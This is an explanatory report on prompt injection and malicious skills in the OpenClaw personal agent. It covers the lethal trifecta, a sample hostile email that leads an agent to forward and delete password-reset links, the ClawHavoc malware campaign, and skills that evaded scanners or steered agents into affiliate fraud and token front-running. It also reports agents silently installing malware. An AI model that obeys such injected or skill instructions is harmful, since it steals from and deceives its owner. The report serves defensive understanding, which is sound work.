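# Prompt injection and malicious plugins in open-source personal AI agents

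## How personal AI agents work and why text can steer them

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions on one person's behalf. It can answer mail, edit files, browse the web and run commands, using that person's accounts and permissions. Open-source personal agents run on the user's own computer, and anyone may inspect, change or extend their code. Two kinds of attack exploit them. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. A malicious skill is an add-on whose author published it to harm the people who install it or to misuse their agents. Both attacks work because plain text controls a language model, and the model cannot reliably tell the owner's text from anyone else's.

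The best known of these agents is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It became Clawdbot at the start of January 2026 and Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, complained about the trademark. Steinberger settled on OpenClaw on 30 January. By 2 March the project had 47,700 forks, which are copies developers make to work on the code, and 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users give stars to projects they like, so the count doesn't show how many people installed OpenClaw. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it, and in March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced a non-profit foundation to look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 at the end of August.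 One of the maintainers, who goes by the name Shadow, had warned early on that people who cannot use a command line cannot use OpenClaw safely.

### One request from start to finish

The central part of an OpenClaw installation is the gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background. According to the project's *Gateway architecture* documentation, each computer runs a single gateway, which holds the connections to all the chat services the user has linked, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. By default it listens only for connections from its own machine. Phones and other computers can join it as "nodes" and give the agent access to their cameras, screens or locations. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each gateway and disclaims any protection between hostile users who share one.

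Suppose the owner asks the agent over Telegram to find an electrician's invoice and put the due date in the calendar. The gateway receives the message and starts a run. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a run consists of taking in the message, assembling the context, calling the model, executing tools, replying and storing the transcript.

The context is all the text the model works from. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists its contents as of May 2026: fixed guidance about tools and safety, a list of available skills, the working directory, the time zone, and files from the user's workspace such as AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md. These files hold the agent's standing instructions, its persona and a long-term summary of what it has learned. OpenClaw pastes them into the prompt on every turn, up to 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in all unless the user changes the limits.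 The context also includes the conversation so far and the new message.

OpenClaw then sends this package over the internet to the company that hosts the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model returns either a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. The model chooses the actions, and OpenClaw carries them out with the owner's permissions. OpenClaw checks that the parameters have the right form, but this check cannot show whether the call serves the owner or someone else. It then runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. For the invoice, the model might request a mail search, receive the text of three messages, request the calendar tool, and only then produce a reply for Telegram.

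The agent's memory consists of files on disk. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md into the context on every turn. Daily notes stay in a folder until the model searches for them, although OpenClaw can add recent ones when the user starts a new session. Scheduled jobs, periodic "heartbeat" checks, and hooks that fire when a new Gmail message arrives can also start runs without a message from the owner, who may be asleep at the time.

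The safety guidance in the system prompt is only advice to the model, according to the OpenClaw documentation. Hard limits have to come from restrictions on tools, a requirement that the owner approve commands, or a sandbox, which is an environment that limits the files, networks and programs the agent can reach.

Some users run the model on their own hardware too. OpenClaw's *Local models* rates this as the strongest option for privacy because prompts can stay on that hardware, though a common configuration uses hosted models as a fallback and sends them some prompts. Users who run models locally lose the safety filters that hosted providers apply. Smaller models are also easier to steer, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, and most home computers can hold only small models. The smallest model that OpenClaw will install and manage needs 8 GiB of memory.

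Chat models use special markers to separate the system's, user's and assistant's text. Some self-hosted servers treat those markers as structure even when they appear inside a web page or an email. This lets an attacker forge the start of a new turn, a risk specific to self-hosting. OpenClaw strips the common markers from external content before the model receives it, and the large hosted providers filter content themselves.

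Running the model locally does not change what the agent can access. It can still use the same files, accounts and command line, and send data out by email or web request. A local model protects the owner from a provider that might snoop on their data, but the provider is not the attacker here.

### What a skill can do

OpenClaw's *Skills* defines a skill as an instruction file that teaches the agent how and when to use tools. The file, named SKILL.md, sits in a folder that sometimes also contains scripts or reference documents. It opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and description. The rest is ordinary prose, which might tell the agent to use a certain tool in a certain way when the user asks for an image. Users install skills with one command from ClawHub (the public marketplace), a code repository or a local folder.

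SKILL.md enters the model's context in two steps. OpenClaw first puts the name, description and location of each eligible skill into the system prompt, which adds about 97 characters per skill plus the text of those fields. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads the full file, and its whole text is added to the conversation. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), which analyzes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's coding agent, describes a skill as a set of instructions injected into the main conversation rather than a separate process or an external tool.

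This lets the author of a skill do more than the word "add-on" suggests. An operating system holds a phone app to the permissions it requested, but a skill has no permissions of its own. According to the OpenClaw documentation, an eligible skill does not grant access to tools, but the instructions in SKILL.md work through the tools the agent already has. A weather skill can include a paragraph telling the agent to collect password files, and if the agent can read files and run commands, the skill system does not stop it. Users can restrict which skills an agent sees, but the documentation warns that this does not restrict the command line, which needs separate limits.

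The loading process gives a skill's author further influence. OpenClaw installs skills from ClawHub in the workspace folder by default. This folder takes precedence over all other sources, so a downloaded skill replaces any skill of the same name that ships with OpenClaw, though OpenClaw logs a warning. The header of SKILL.md can also list programs the skill needs and where to download them, and a checksum for the download is optional. Attackers used this influence in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub in early 2026.

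### Instructions and data in one stream

A user has to install a malicious skill, but prompt injection puts the attacker's text into the agent's context without the user installing anything. The developer Simon Willison popularised the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases, because both arise when a system mixes trusted and untrusted text.

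Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the system, such as a customer whose message makes a shop's chatbot disregard the shop's rules. The person typing to a personal agent is normally its owner, so direct injection matters mostly where strangers can message the agent, for example in a group chat. Indirect prompt injection comes from content that the agent reads while doing something else. For example, a job applicant with no access to a recruiter's software might hide a sentence in a CV that tells the software to approve the application. Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. A jailbreak may embarrass the company that made the model, whereas an injection makes the model act against the interests of the person it works for.

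Prompt injection lacks the kind of standard fix that SQL injection has. A website that looks up customers by name might build its database command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL, the language used for database commands. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then insert a command of their own. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the placeholder, so nothing in the visitor's text can run as a command.

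*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this fix has no equivalent for language models. It calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine already handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. It receives the system prompt, the owner's request, a SKILL.md file and a stranger's email as one sequence.

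Developers can try to make a model distinguish instructions from data by training it to prioritize its operator's instructions, running a detector over incoming text, or labeling that text as data. OpenClaw takes the last approach, wrapping external content in boundary markers with a note of its source. But the markers are more text in the same sequence, and training gives the model only a tendency to follow them. They make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction but don't rule it out.

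David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection was. He compares it instead to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks a program's privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he describes a language model as "inherently confusable". He therefore advises builders to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the system can do by means that do not depend on the model. If the remaining risk is too great for the task, he advises against using a language model for it.

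This argument shows that no guarantee is available, but it does not show how often attacks work. Models have become better at resisting them. The OpenClaw documentation cites a crowdsourced contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attackers succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The documentation also reports that attackers who adapt to state-of-the-art defences succeed more than 80 per cent of the time.

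Even the low figure of 0.5 per cent is worrying when an attempt takes only one email. If attempts were independent, which is a crude assumption, an attacker who made two hundred would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Willison has a similar complaint about commercial filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

### An inbox with one hostile message

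The mechanism is easiest to see in a chore that people actually hand to such agents. An owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The model requests the mail tool, and OpenClaw returns the text of, say, thirty messages. One of them comes from a stranger and contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant. It claims that the owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to an outside address and then deleted. (Willison uses an example of this sort.)

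The context now holds the owner's request and the stranger's paragraph. The model produces a continuation that its training makes likely, often a plain summary, perhaps with a remark about the odd message. Sometimes it instead produces a tool call that searches the mailbox for password reset links. OpenClaw runs the call because it has the right form and the owner has allowed the mail tool. Two more calls forward the links to the attacker and delete the originals. The attacker has already asked several websites to reset the owner's passwords, and can now use the links to choose new ones. The owner receives a summary of the other twenty-nine messages.

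The agent acted only through accounts the owner had connected and tools the owner had switched on, so the attacker did not have to break into anything. A model also does not always produce the same output from the same text, so an owner who sees the agent ignore a hostile message in one test has learned little about whether it will ignore that message again.

Willison calls the combination that makes such a theft possible the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. Connecting an agent to a mailbox gives it all three. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, but which abilities the agent loses depends on which one is removed.

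An agent cannot leak private data it has no access to. An owner can set this up by giving the agent its own new mailbox and no access to personal files. The stranger's paragraph still reaches the model and may still make it send mail, but the reset links are in a mailbox the agent cannot read. This setup also makes the agent of little use for managing the owner's own correspondence.

An attacker cannot reach the model if the agent reads no untrusted content. A mail agent could accept messages only from known senders, but this would make it much less useful and would fail if an attacker took over a known sender's account. OpenClaw recommends a compromise in which a separate reader agent without tools summarises incoming mail and passes the summary to the main agent. The reader cannot forward anything, but a hostile instruction might survive into its summary, so this reduces the main agent's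 exposure without eliminating it. The user also has to set this up carefully, because OpenClaw's Gmail hook gives every message its own conversation but leaves the agent that handles it with its usual tools. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, an agent reading a stranger's message should not be able to forward the owner's mail, because the stranger is not allowed to.

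Software companies have mostly chosen to stop the theft at its last step, by blocking the routes through which data can leave. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the problem, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, and reports that the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually in this way. Such routes are easy to overlook. Stolen text can leave in a web request, or in the address of an image the agent loads or a link it offers the user. For an agent with a command line, blocking every route comes close to cutting it off from the network.

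The trifecta describes only data theft. If an agent has a tool that can delete files, an injected instruction can make it delete a folder even when it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. An owner who has removed either of those two parts can still lose files.

A company that sells a finished product can decide which part to remove, but OpenClaw users put the combination together themselves by linking a mailbox, turning on web access and installing skills. Willison warns that no vendor can then step in. The OpenClaw project takes much the same view. VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* reports that the project uses its GitHub security page to tell operators to assume that injected content can manipulate the agent. The project counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it crosses a boundary such as authentication,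 tool policy or the sandbox. Given the NCSC's argument, this is a reasonable policy for a software project, but it leaves the boundaries to the owner, and the sandbox is off by default.

### Where attacks enter

The content an agent reads is its largest attack surface. Web pages, search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry instructions, even if only the owner can message the agent. The owner only has to make an ordinary request that happens to lead the agent to the planted text. The chance that the model then follows the instructions depends on the model and the attacker's skill.

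Attackers have better odds with a skill once someone installs it. The agent is supposed to take instructions from the skill's SKILL.md file, so training a model to ignore stray commands in emails is likely to help less. A skill can also include scripts, which are conventional programs that can do the damage once the model starts them. The hard part for the attacker is getting people to choose the skill.

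Stored memory can make a single successful injection persist. Once the agent has written an attacker's sentence into MEMORY.md, OpenClaw adds that sentence to the context on every later turn, even after the owner deletes the email it came from. Agents can also save and revise their own skills, so planted text can persist there too. This persistence is one reason some researchers compare these attacks to malware and call them promptware.

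An attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent's own code doesn't need to influence the model. The gateway is a network service that holds the keys to the owner's accounts, and a mistake in how it admits connections can expose them, as with other server software. For example, OpenClaw's gateway can approve new devices without asking when they connect directly from the same computer. The devices must still authenticate, but automatic approval depends on the gateway correctly identifying which connections are local.

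## The ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub

In late January 2026, attackers began to fill ClawHub with malicious skills. Most of these skills had setup instructions that led users to install a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys, though the skills themselves contained no malware. The security company Koi named the campaign in *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report on its audit of every skill then on the marketplace. Koi's Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with the help of his own OpenClaw bot, which had regularly been getting new skills from ClawHub.

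### From upload to theft

The earliest malicious skill that researchers have dated appeared on 27 January. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on future events. In a separate investigation, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), Paul McCarty traced the bot to an account called aslaep123. The account published several more skills over the next two days, including one for the crypto exchange Bybit.

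On 31 January the pace picked up sharply. An account called hightower6eu repeatedly published the same few skills, adding a different string of random characters to the name each time. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 copies of one called "auto-updater". Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, interprets such mass publishing as an attempt to get as many installations as possible before anyone notices.

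The skills imitated tools that OpenClaw users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency wallets and trackers, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 Polymarket bots, 28 updaters and 17 connectors for Google Workspace. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Cryptocurrency was the main target. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of the malicious skills the company saw in the first week of February were related to cryptocurrency. Anyone who has a wallet's private key controls the money in it, and some skills for the Solana blockchain are written to read that key from a plain text file.

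The documentation looked professional and, in the early skills, ran to between 500 and 700 lines. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, suggests that an AI system wrote it. The documentation included a claim, often under the heading "Prerequisites", that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program with a name such as "openclaw-agent" or "AuthTool", which was in fact the malware.

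On Windows, the instructions linked to an archive on GitHub and gave the user its password. The password protection stopped antivirus scanners from looking inside the archive. According to Koi, the archive contained a trojan that recorded keystrokes and could capture passwords and API keys, the codes that let software use online services. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, adds only in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that several engines classed the program as a trojan. Researchers studied the macOS program much more closely.

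On Macs, the instructions sent users to a public code-sharing site, which displayed a command to paste into the Terminal. The command printed a reassuring web address, in some versions one of Apple's, but did not contact it. The rest of the command was encoded in Base64, which made it unreadable at a glance. Once decoded, it fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script downloaded the malware, removed the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files, and ran it. Unit 42 points out that the attackers could change the malware without editing the skill on ClawHub, because the skill only linked to the code-sharing site.

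The Mac program was almost certainly Atomic Stealer (AMOS), an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, keys and wallet data and sends them to an attacker. Its makers rent it out over Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. VirusTotal, Antiy CERT, Bitdefender and the Japanese security company Trend Micro also identified AMOS. OpenSourceMalware instead identified a new strain of another family, NovaStealer. Bitdefender examined a file with the same name from the same server and classed it as AMOS, so the researchers probably disagree about the program's label, not what it does.

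In an infection that Trend Micro followed to its end, the program opened a fake system window that asked for the user's password. It then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, which an OpenClaw user might already have granted. It collected files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, along with Apple Notes and the passwords and certificates in Apple's keychain, and uploaded them in a ZIP file. It could also take cookies and saved passwords from 19 browsers and data from more than 150 cryptocurrency wallets.

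This variant did not set itself up to survive a restart, and attackers who already have the passwords may not need it to. However, Unit 42 found that auto-updater skills set up scheduled jobs that kept the connection to the attackers' server open even after the user had removed the skill.

### ClickFix

The fake prerequisite is a version of ClickFix, a technique that has spread worldwide since 2024. Usually, a web page shows a fake error and tells the user to fix it by copying and running a command. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the victim's software, because the victim starts the malware and the operating system treats the command as the victim's own. On ClawHub, the attackers presented the command as an installation step instead of a repair.

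That made the trick more convincing. A website that asks a visitor to open a terminal looks odd, but people who install AI tools routinely open one. Antiy CERT argues, without giving figures, that technically skilled users are especially exposed because beginners often cannot find the command window. The argument fits OpenClaw, whose maintainer had warned away people who cannot use a command line.

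The technique also got past conventional scanners. When VirusTotal examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" from hightower6eu, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the package held almost no code and the malicious part was its instructions. VirusTotal caught the skill by having a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read the instructions and summarise what they would do to a computer.

### When the agent runs the command

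In most accounts of the campaign, a person reads the instructions and pastes the command. The agent also reads SKILL.md and can often run commands itself. Trend Micro found 39 skills, overlapping heavily with Koi's list, that could get OpenClaw to do the installation. Their SKILL.md files listed a command-line tool as a requirement and linked to installation instructions. OpenClaw opened the link and read the instructions, and what it did next depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either installed the tool silently or kept asking the user to install it. Trend Micro does not report how many times it tried each model, so its test does not show how often each outcome occurs.

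The agent could fetch and start the program, but these infections still involved a human. The fake window prompted the owner for a password, and the request seemed to come from macOS.

An agent can also mislead its owner without running anything. In *From magic to malware*, Jason Meller (2026), who writes for the password-manager company 1Password, describes a Twitter tool that was then the most downloaded skill on ClawHub. It led to a page designed to make the agent run a command. Meller warns that even an agent with no command line can summarise such a step as the standard way to install the tool, so the owner hears the attacker's request from an assistant they trust.

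Which defences help depends on whether the agent or its owner runs the command. A sandbox or an approval rule limits the commands the agent runs, but not those the owner pastes into a separate terminal. Teaching owners never to paste commands from strangers helps little if the agent can run them without asking.

### Skills that needed no fake prerequisite

Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, it placed six outside the main campaign. Two of these, better-polymarket and polymarket-all-in-one, appeared to be functional search tools for Polymarket but contained one hostile line at around line 180 of the code. Whenever the user searched for a market, that line opened a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and gives the attacker a live command line. Unlike AMOS, which takes what it was programmed to take, a reverse shell lets the attacker look around, install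 more software and try to reach other machines. Koi thinks the attacker put the line there because reviewers concentrate on installation code.

A weather skill called rankaj read the settings file in which OpenClaw stored keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside web address. The AMOS variant that Trend Micro studied did not steal files of this type, and the company could not explain why. Bitdefender describes a "sync" utility that kept searching the agent's workspace for private keys and sending them out. Neither skill prompted the user to install anything else, so a user who had learned to refuse suspicious prerequisites would have had no warning.

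The other three skills on Koi's separate list, including the trading bot of 27 January, came from aslaep123. Koi listed them separately because they used the "AuthTool" story, but their Mac version fetched its malware from the same server as the main campaign. Grouping the skills by server would therefore put 338 in the campaign, instead of Koi's 335.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals of malicious skills range from 14 to 1,184. Much of the difference comes from timing. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* covered an early version of McCarty's report, which listed at least 14 skills from 27 to 29 January. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, gave more than 230 for the period up to 1 February. McCarty had counted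 386 by 3 February.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among all those on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Malicious skills from hightower6eu alone | 314 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven suspect accounts | 386 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |
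| Bitdefender | First week of February | Malicious share of the skills it analysed | About 17% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Malicious skills found as the marketplace grew | 824 of more than 10,700 (8%) |

Koi's original figure is the easiest to interpret, because the audit covered the whole marketplace and Yomtov validated every finding. OpenSourceMalware tallied uploads by account, and its count of 386 includes at least one skill, a Tesla tool, that its own table marks as not malicious. The report also assigns all 386 to the second wave of uploads, although the count includes accounts from the first.

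Antiy CERT counted far more malicious skills, 1,184, by searching ClawHub's history, which still held skills that the marketplace had taken down. It attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu, against 354 in McCarty's tally, and 390 to sakaen736jih, an account McCarty does not list. Most of the 1,184 were no longer on the marketplace when Antiy reported, so the count does not mean that a third of the 3,498 skills ClawHub then offered were malicious.

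Bitdefender reported 17 per cent without giving the number of skills it analysed, so readers cannot convert the figure into a count or compare it properly with Koi's 12 per cent. Bitdefender's share may be higher because attackers were still uploading after Koi's audit, but it may also have drawn a different sample or used a broader definition. Koi's own count more than doubled by 16 February, while its share fell from 12 to about 8 per cent because ClawHub had nearly quadrupled in size.

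All these figures count listings, and a few people can create many listings. The account hightower6eu published 92 per cent of McCarty's total. Antiy found only twelve accounts, and two of them, hightower6eu and sakaen736jih, published 90 per cent of its total. Some of the accounts may have belonged to the same person. McCarty linked aslaep123 to another publisher, zaycv, whose skills downloaded files from aslaep123's GitHub account. In the second wave, 353 skills relied on two GitHub repositories for their malware.

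### Why the campaign was cheap

According to The Hacker News, ClawHub's only restriction on publishing was that the publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old. The Verge Today's *Openclaw ai skill clawhub extensions security nightmare* (2026) presents this rule as part of the response to the attacks, so it may not have applied when the first malicious skills went up. It would have been a small obstacle anyway, since a GitHub account is free and one account could publish hundreds of skills.

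The attackers also did not have to hide their work from reviewers. OpenSourceMalware saw no evidence that ClawHub scanned skills with any security tool. Many of the hostile instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, and McCarty's team found its first one within minutes.

The rest of the campaign also took little money or effort. AMOS was available for rent, GitHub and code-sharing sites hosted parts of the delivery chain, and the attackers needed only a new name to publish another copy of a skill. Unit 42 found their main server still in use more than three months after the first public reports.

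### The first response

McCarty contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times by email and on social media. Steinberger replied that he was too busy to deal with the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026). Within days, though, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester and early critic of the project, volunteered to help and became its security representative. By 3 February the project had removed the skills by hand, according to a notice on GitHub.

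Steinberger also added a way to report skills. According to ClawHub's documentation, any signed-in user can report a skill but must give a reason. ClawHub automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. Moderators can then restore it, delete it or ban the publisher. Each user can have up to 20 active reports at a time.

Reporting can work against a single bad skill that several people notice, but it is poorly suited to mass uploading. Hiding the 354 skills that McCarty attributed to hightower6eu would have taken 1,416 reports, from at least 71 users with 20 active reports each, unless a moderator banned the account first. Users can report a skill only after they find it, and some may have installed it by then. Four people acting together could also hide a legitimate skill until a moderator restored it, although ClawHub threatens to ban users who abuse reporting.

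Attackers soon returned after removal. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by Snyk, another security company, describes a fake ClawHub tool published by zaycv. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, and later that day Snyk's researchers found it again under a slightly different name. The new version had nearly 100 installations by the time they reported it. On 5 February Antiy CERT could still reach 60 malicious packages from another account. ClawHub later arranged for VirusTotal to scan published skills.

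### Downloads and victims

Nobody has established how many people lost data or money. The available figures are for downloads: almost 7,000 for hightower6eu according to OpenSourceMalware, 7,743 for the fake ClawHub tool that Snyk followed, and 14,285 for the 60 packages that Antiy CERT found still online.

In the main campaign, downloading a skill did not by itself cause an infection, because the user or their agent still had to follow the fake prerequisite instructions. Some of the downloads probably came from researchers, since companies such as Koi were collecting skills in bulk to examine them. The 7,000 downloads average about 20 for each of the 354 skills, few enough that automated collection could account for a noticeable share.

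Download counts can also be faked. O'Reilly showed this before he joined the project by publishing a test skill with a backdoor and artificially inflating its popularity, which led many real users to download it. The attackers could have done the same. But ClawHub's counts may not include all exposure, because Trend Micro also found the malicious skills on other skill sites and on GitHub.

Antiy CERT states that the skills had infected Windows and macOS users by 30 January, but it gives no evidence, and the statement appears in an AI-generated timeline at the end of its report. Koi, OpenSourceMalware, VirusTotal and Trend Micro all analysed the malware, but none identifies a victim or an amount stolen. This is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because, according to Bitdefender, victims of this kind of theft often notice nothing until the money has gone, and even then they may not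 connect the loss with a skill they once installed.

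## Malicious skills that passed ClawHub's scanners

In February 2026, in response to ClawHavoc, ClawHub began to scan every published skill. Unit 42 searched the marketplace from then until May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them used no malware, only instructions that the agent followed. In June the security firm AIR demonstrated another weakness. It published a harmless skill, waited for people to install it, and then changed a web page from which their agents took instructions.

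### What the scanners examine

The February system relied on VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs a new skill's files into an archive with details of the publisher and version. It then computes a hash, a short string that identifies the archive, and looks for it in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical archive, it returns the earlier verdict immediately. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new scan.

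VirusTotal checks the files for known malware. Its language-model tool, Code Insight, also reads the package, starting with SKILL.md, then the scripts and other files it refers to. It looks for signs that the skill would download and run outside code, read sensitive data, use the network, or push the agent into unsafe behaviour.

ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills every day. OpenClaw warned at the outset that a clean scan does not make a skill safe, and that harmful instructions in natural language will not match a virus signature.

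ClawHub soon added its own scanner, later called ClawScan, which uses a language model to compare what a skill claims to do with what it needs and can do. In March, the ClawHub listing for *nvidia-nemoclaw*, a skill for installing OpenClaw in a sandbox, showed "suspicious" verdicts from both VirusTotal and OpenClaw. OpenClaw's scanner found that the skill's requirements, including an NVIDIA access key, fitted its stated purpose, but flagged that the publisher had not declared any required credentials in the listing. A careful attacker could avoid this flag by declaring the credentials, which an honest author could easily forget to do.

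On 1 June OpenClaw announced a larger system that checks each new version before publication. VirusTotal is now one of three scanners. The second is a static analysis, which searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. The third, NVIDIA's open-source SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities, risky dependencies and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. An OpenAI coding agent then weighs the three results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and gives the final ClawScan verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. Every skill also gets a "Skill Card" that states who published it, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub verifies this information instead of copying the publisher's description.

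SkillSpector's findings are only advisory. The tool flagged nearly half of the 67,453 skill versions in a dataset that OpenClaw released with the announcement, so automatic blocking would have removed much of the marketplace. ClawScan rated 25,504 of those versions suspicious and 206 malicious. If suspicious skills remain available, as they did under the February rules, users see a warning on 38 per cent of listings and have to decide which warnings matter, and many will probably learn to ignore them.

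Two days after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that it had got an openly malicious test skill past both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner, though it did not test SkillSpector. Trail of Bits approved of a simpler ClawHub rule that admits only certain file types and excludes compiled programs and archives. This rule removes many places to hide malicious code and hardly restricts what a legitimate skill can do. The company objected more broadly that attackers can keep revising a skill and retesting it against a scanner until it passes. Adding more scanners slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

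### Two familiar attacks that ClawHub missed

Unit 42 reported the five skills to ClawHub, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so these five cases don't show how often the scanners failed. An "unblocked" skill could also be one that the scanners had passed, had not yet reached a verdict on, or had only found suspicious.

Two of the five skills were assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. One account published both on 17 May. Both used ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite, with the command placed on an outside page. That command installed a Mac infostealer that differed from AMOS and came from a new server. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the skills and gave no verdict on the other, but users could download both.

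As in ClawHavoc, the malware was outside the package, where a virus scan could not detect it. The language-model review should have recognised the trick, because it had access to the instructions and more than 300 skills had used the same trick three months earlier. ClawHub had added that kind of review to catch known patterns in plain text.

Another skill, omnicogg, was advertised as a way to connect the agent to services such as Reddit, Steam and Spotify. It delivered AMOS from the main ClawHavoc server. The malicious command was in a documentation file that the publisher had padded with meaningless characters until it was larger than many scanners will process. VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. Unit 42 wrote that ClawScan was still reviewing the skill in mid-May, but its screenshot shows that ClawScan had passed it.

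The content analysis failed here because of the file's size, and the failure was avoidable. A scanner should not mark a file as clean when it cannot read all of it, and a marketplace could refuse abnormally long documentation, a limit few honest authors would notice. The security company JFrog had publicly described omnicogg in March, but users could still download it from ClawHub two months later. The daily rescans did not solve the problem, presumably because each one applied the same limits to the same file.

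### Commissions and a token scheme

The skill money-radar gave users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore financial advice, comparing banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and services for sending money abroad. Whenever someone used it, the agent first had to fetch a list of about 60 products from a website chosen by the publisher. Each product came with an affiliate link, which earns a commission for whoever referred the customer. SKILL.md instructed the agent to always use these links.

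The publisher could therefore change the recommendations on every user's computer by editing the list. Unit 42 calls this "runtime affiliate injection". In older forms of affiliate fraud, software replaces a link the user was about to click. With money-radar, the agent also produced the recommendation, and the user received it as advice from their assistant.

Unit 42 describes the skill letssendit as a scheme to profit from a meme token, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly because others are buying it. The skill's instructions led agents to send Solana cryptocurrency to a wallet the operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the new token before giving the agents their share. The token's price rose automatically with each purchase, so the earliest buyer paid the least. This is a form of front-running, or trading ahead of orders that one knows are coming.

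The token would then go on public sale. Outside buyers might mistake the agents' coordinated purchases for independent interest and push the price up further, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Some of the likely victims had never installed the skill or even used OpenClaw. Unit 42 does not report how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

Neither scheme needed a malicious program. The agent used tools its owner had provided to fetch a list, recommend products or send a payment. Fetching current products is normal for a price-comparison skill, and an owner who installs a skill for buying new tokens presumably expects the agent to spend money. Checking each skill's behaviour against its stated purpose might therefore find no conflict.

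The harm came from the publisher's interests. Comparison websites also earn commissions, and the honesty of their advice depends largely on how they choose products and what they tell customers. Money-radar's instruction to use the tracking links was openly visible in SKILL.md, in Chinese, but someone who only asked the agent for advice would not see it. To assess letssendit, a reviewer would have to know what the operator did with the wallet and the early tokens, and much of that happened outside the package.

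A scanner could still have raised an alarm by checking the reputation of money-radar's website, which researchers had already linked to attacks that trick people into pasting harmful commands. A payment to a wallet chosen by a skill's publisher should also require the owner's explicit approval, whether or not the skill is fraudulent. That would protect owners who understand the offer, but not the outside buyers. Unit 42's study ended before SkillSpector joined the pipeline, so it does not show whether the newer system would have stopped either skill.

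### AIR's changing web page

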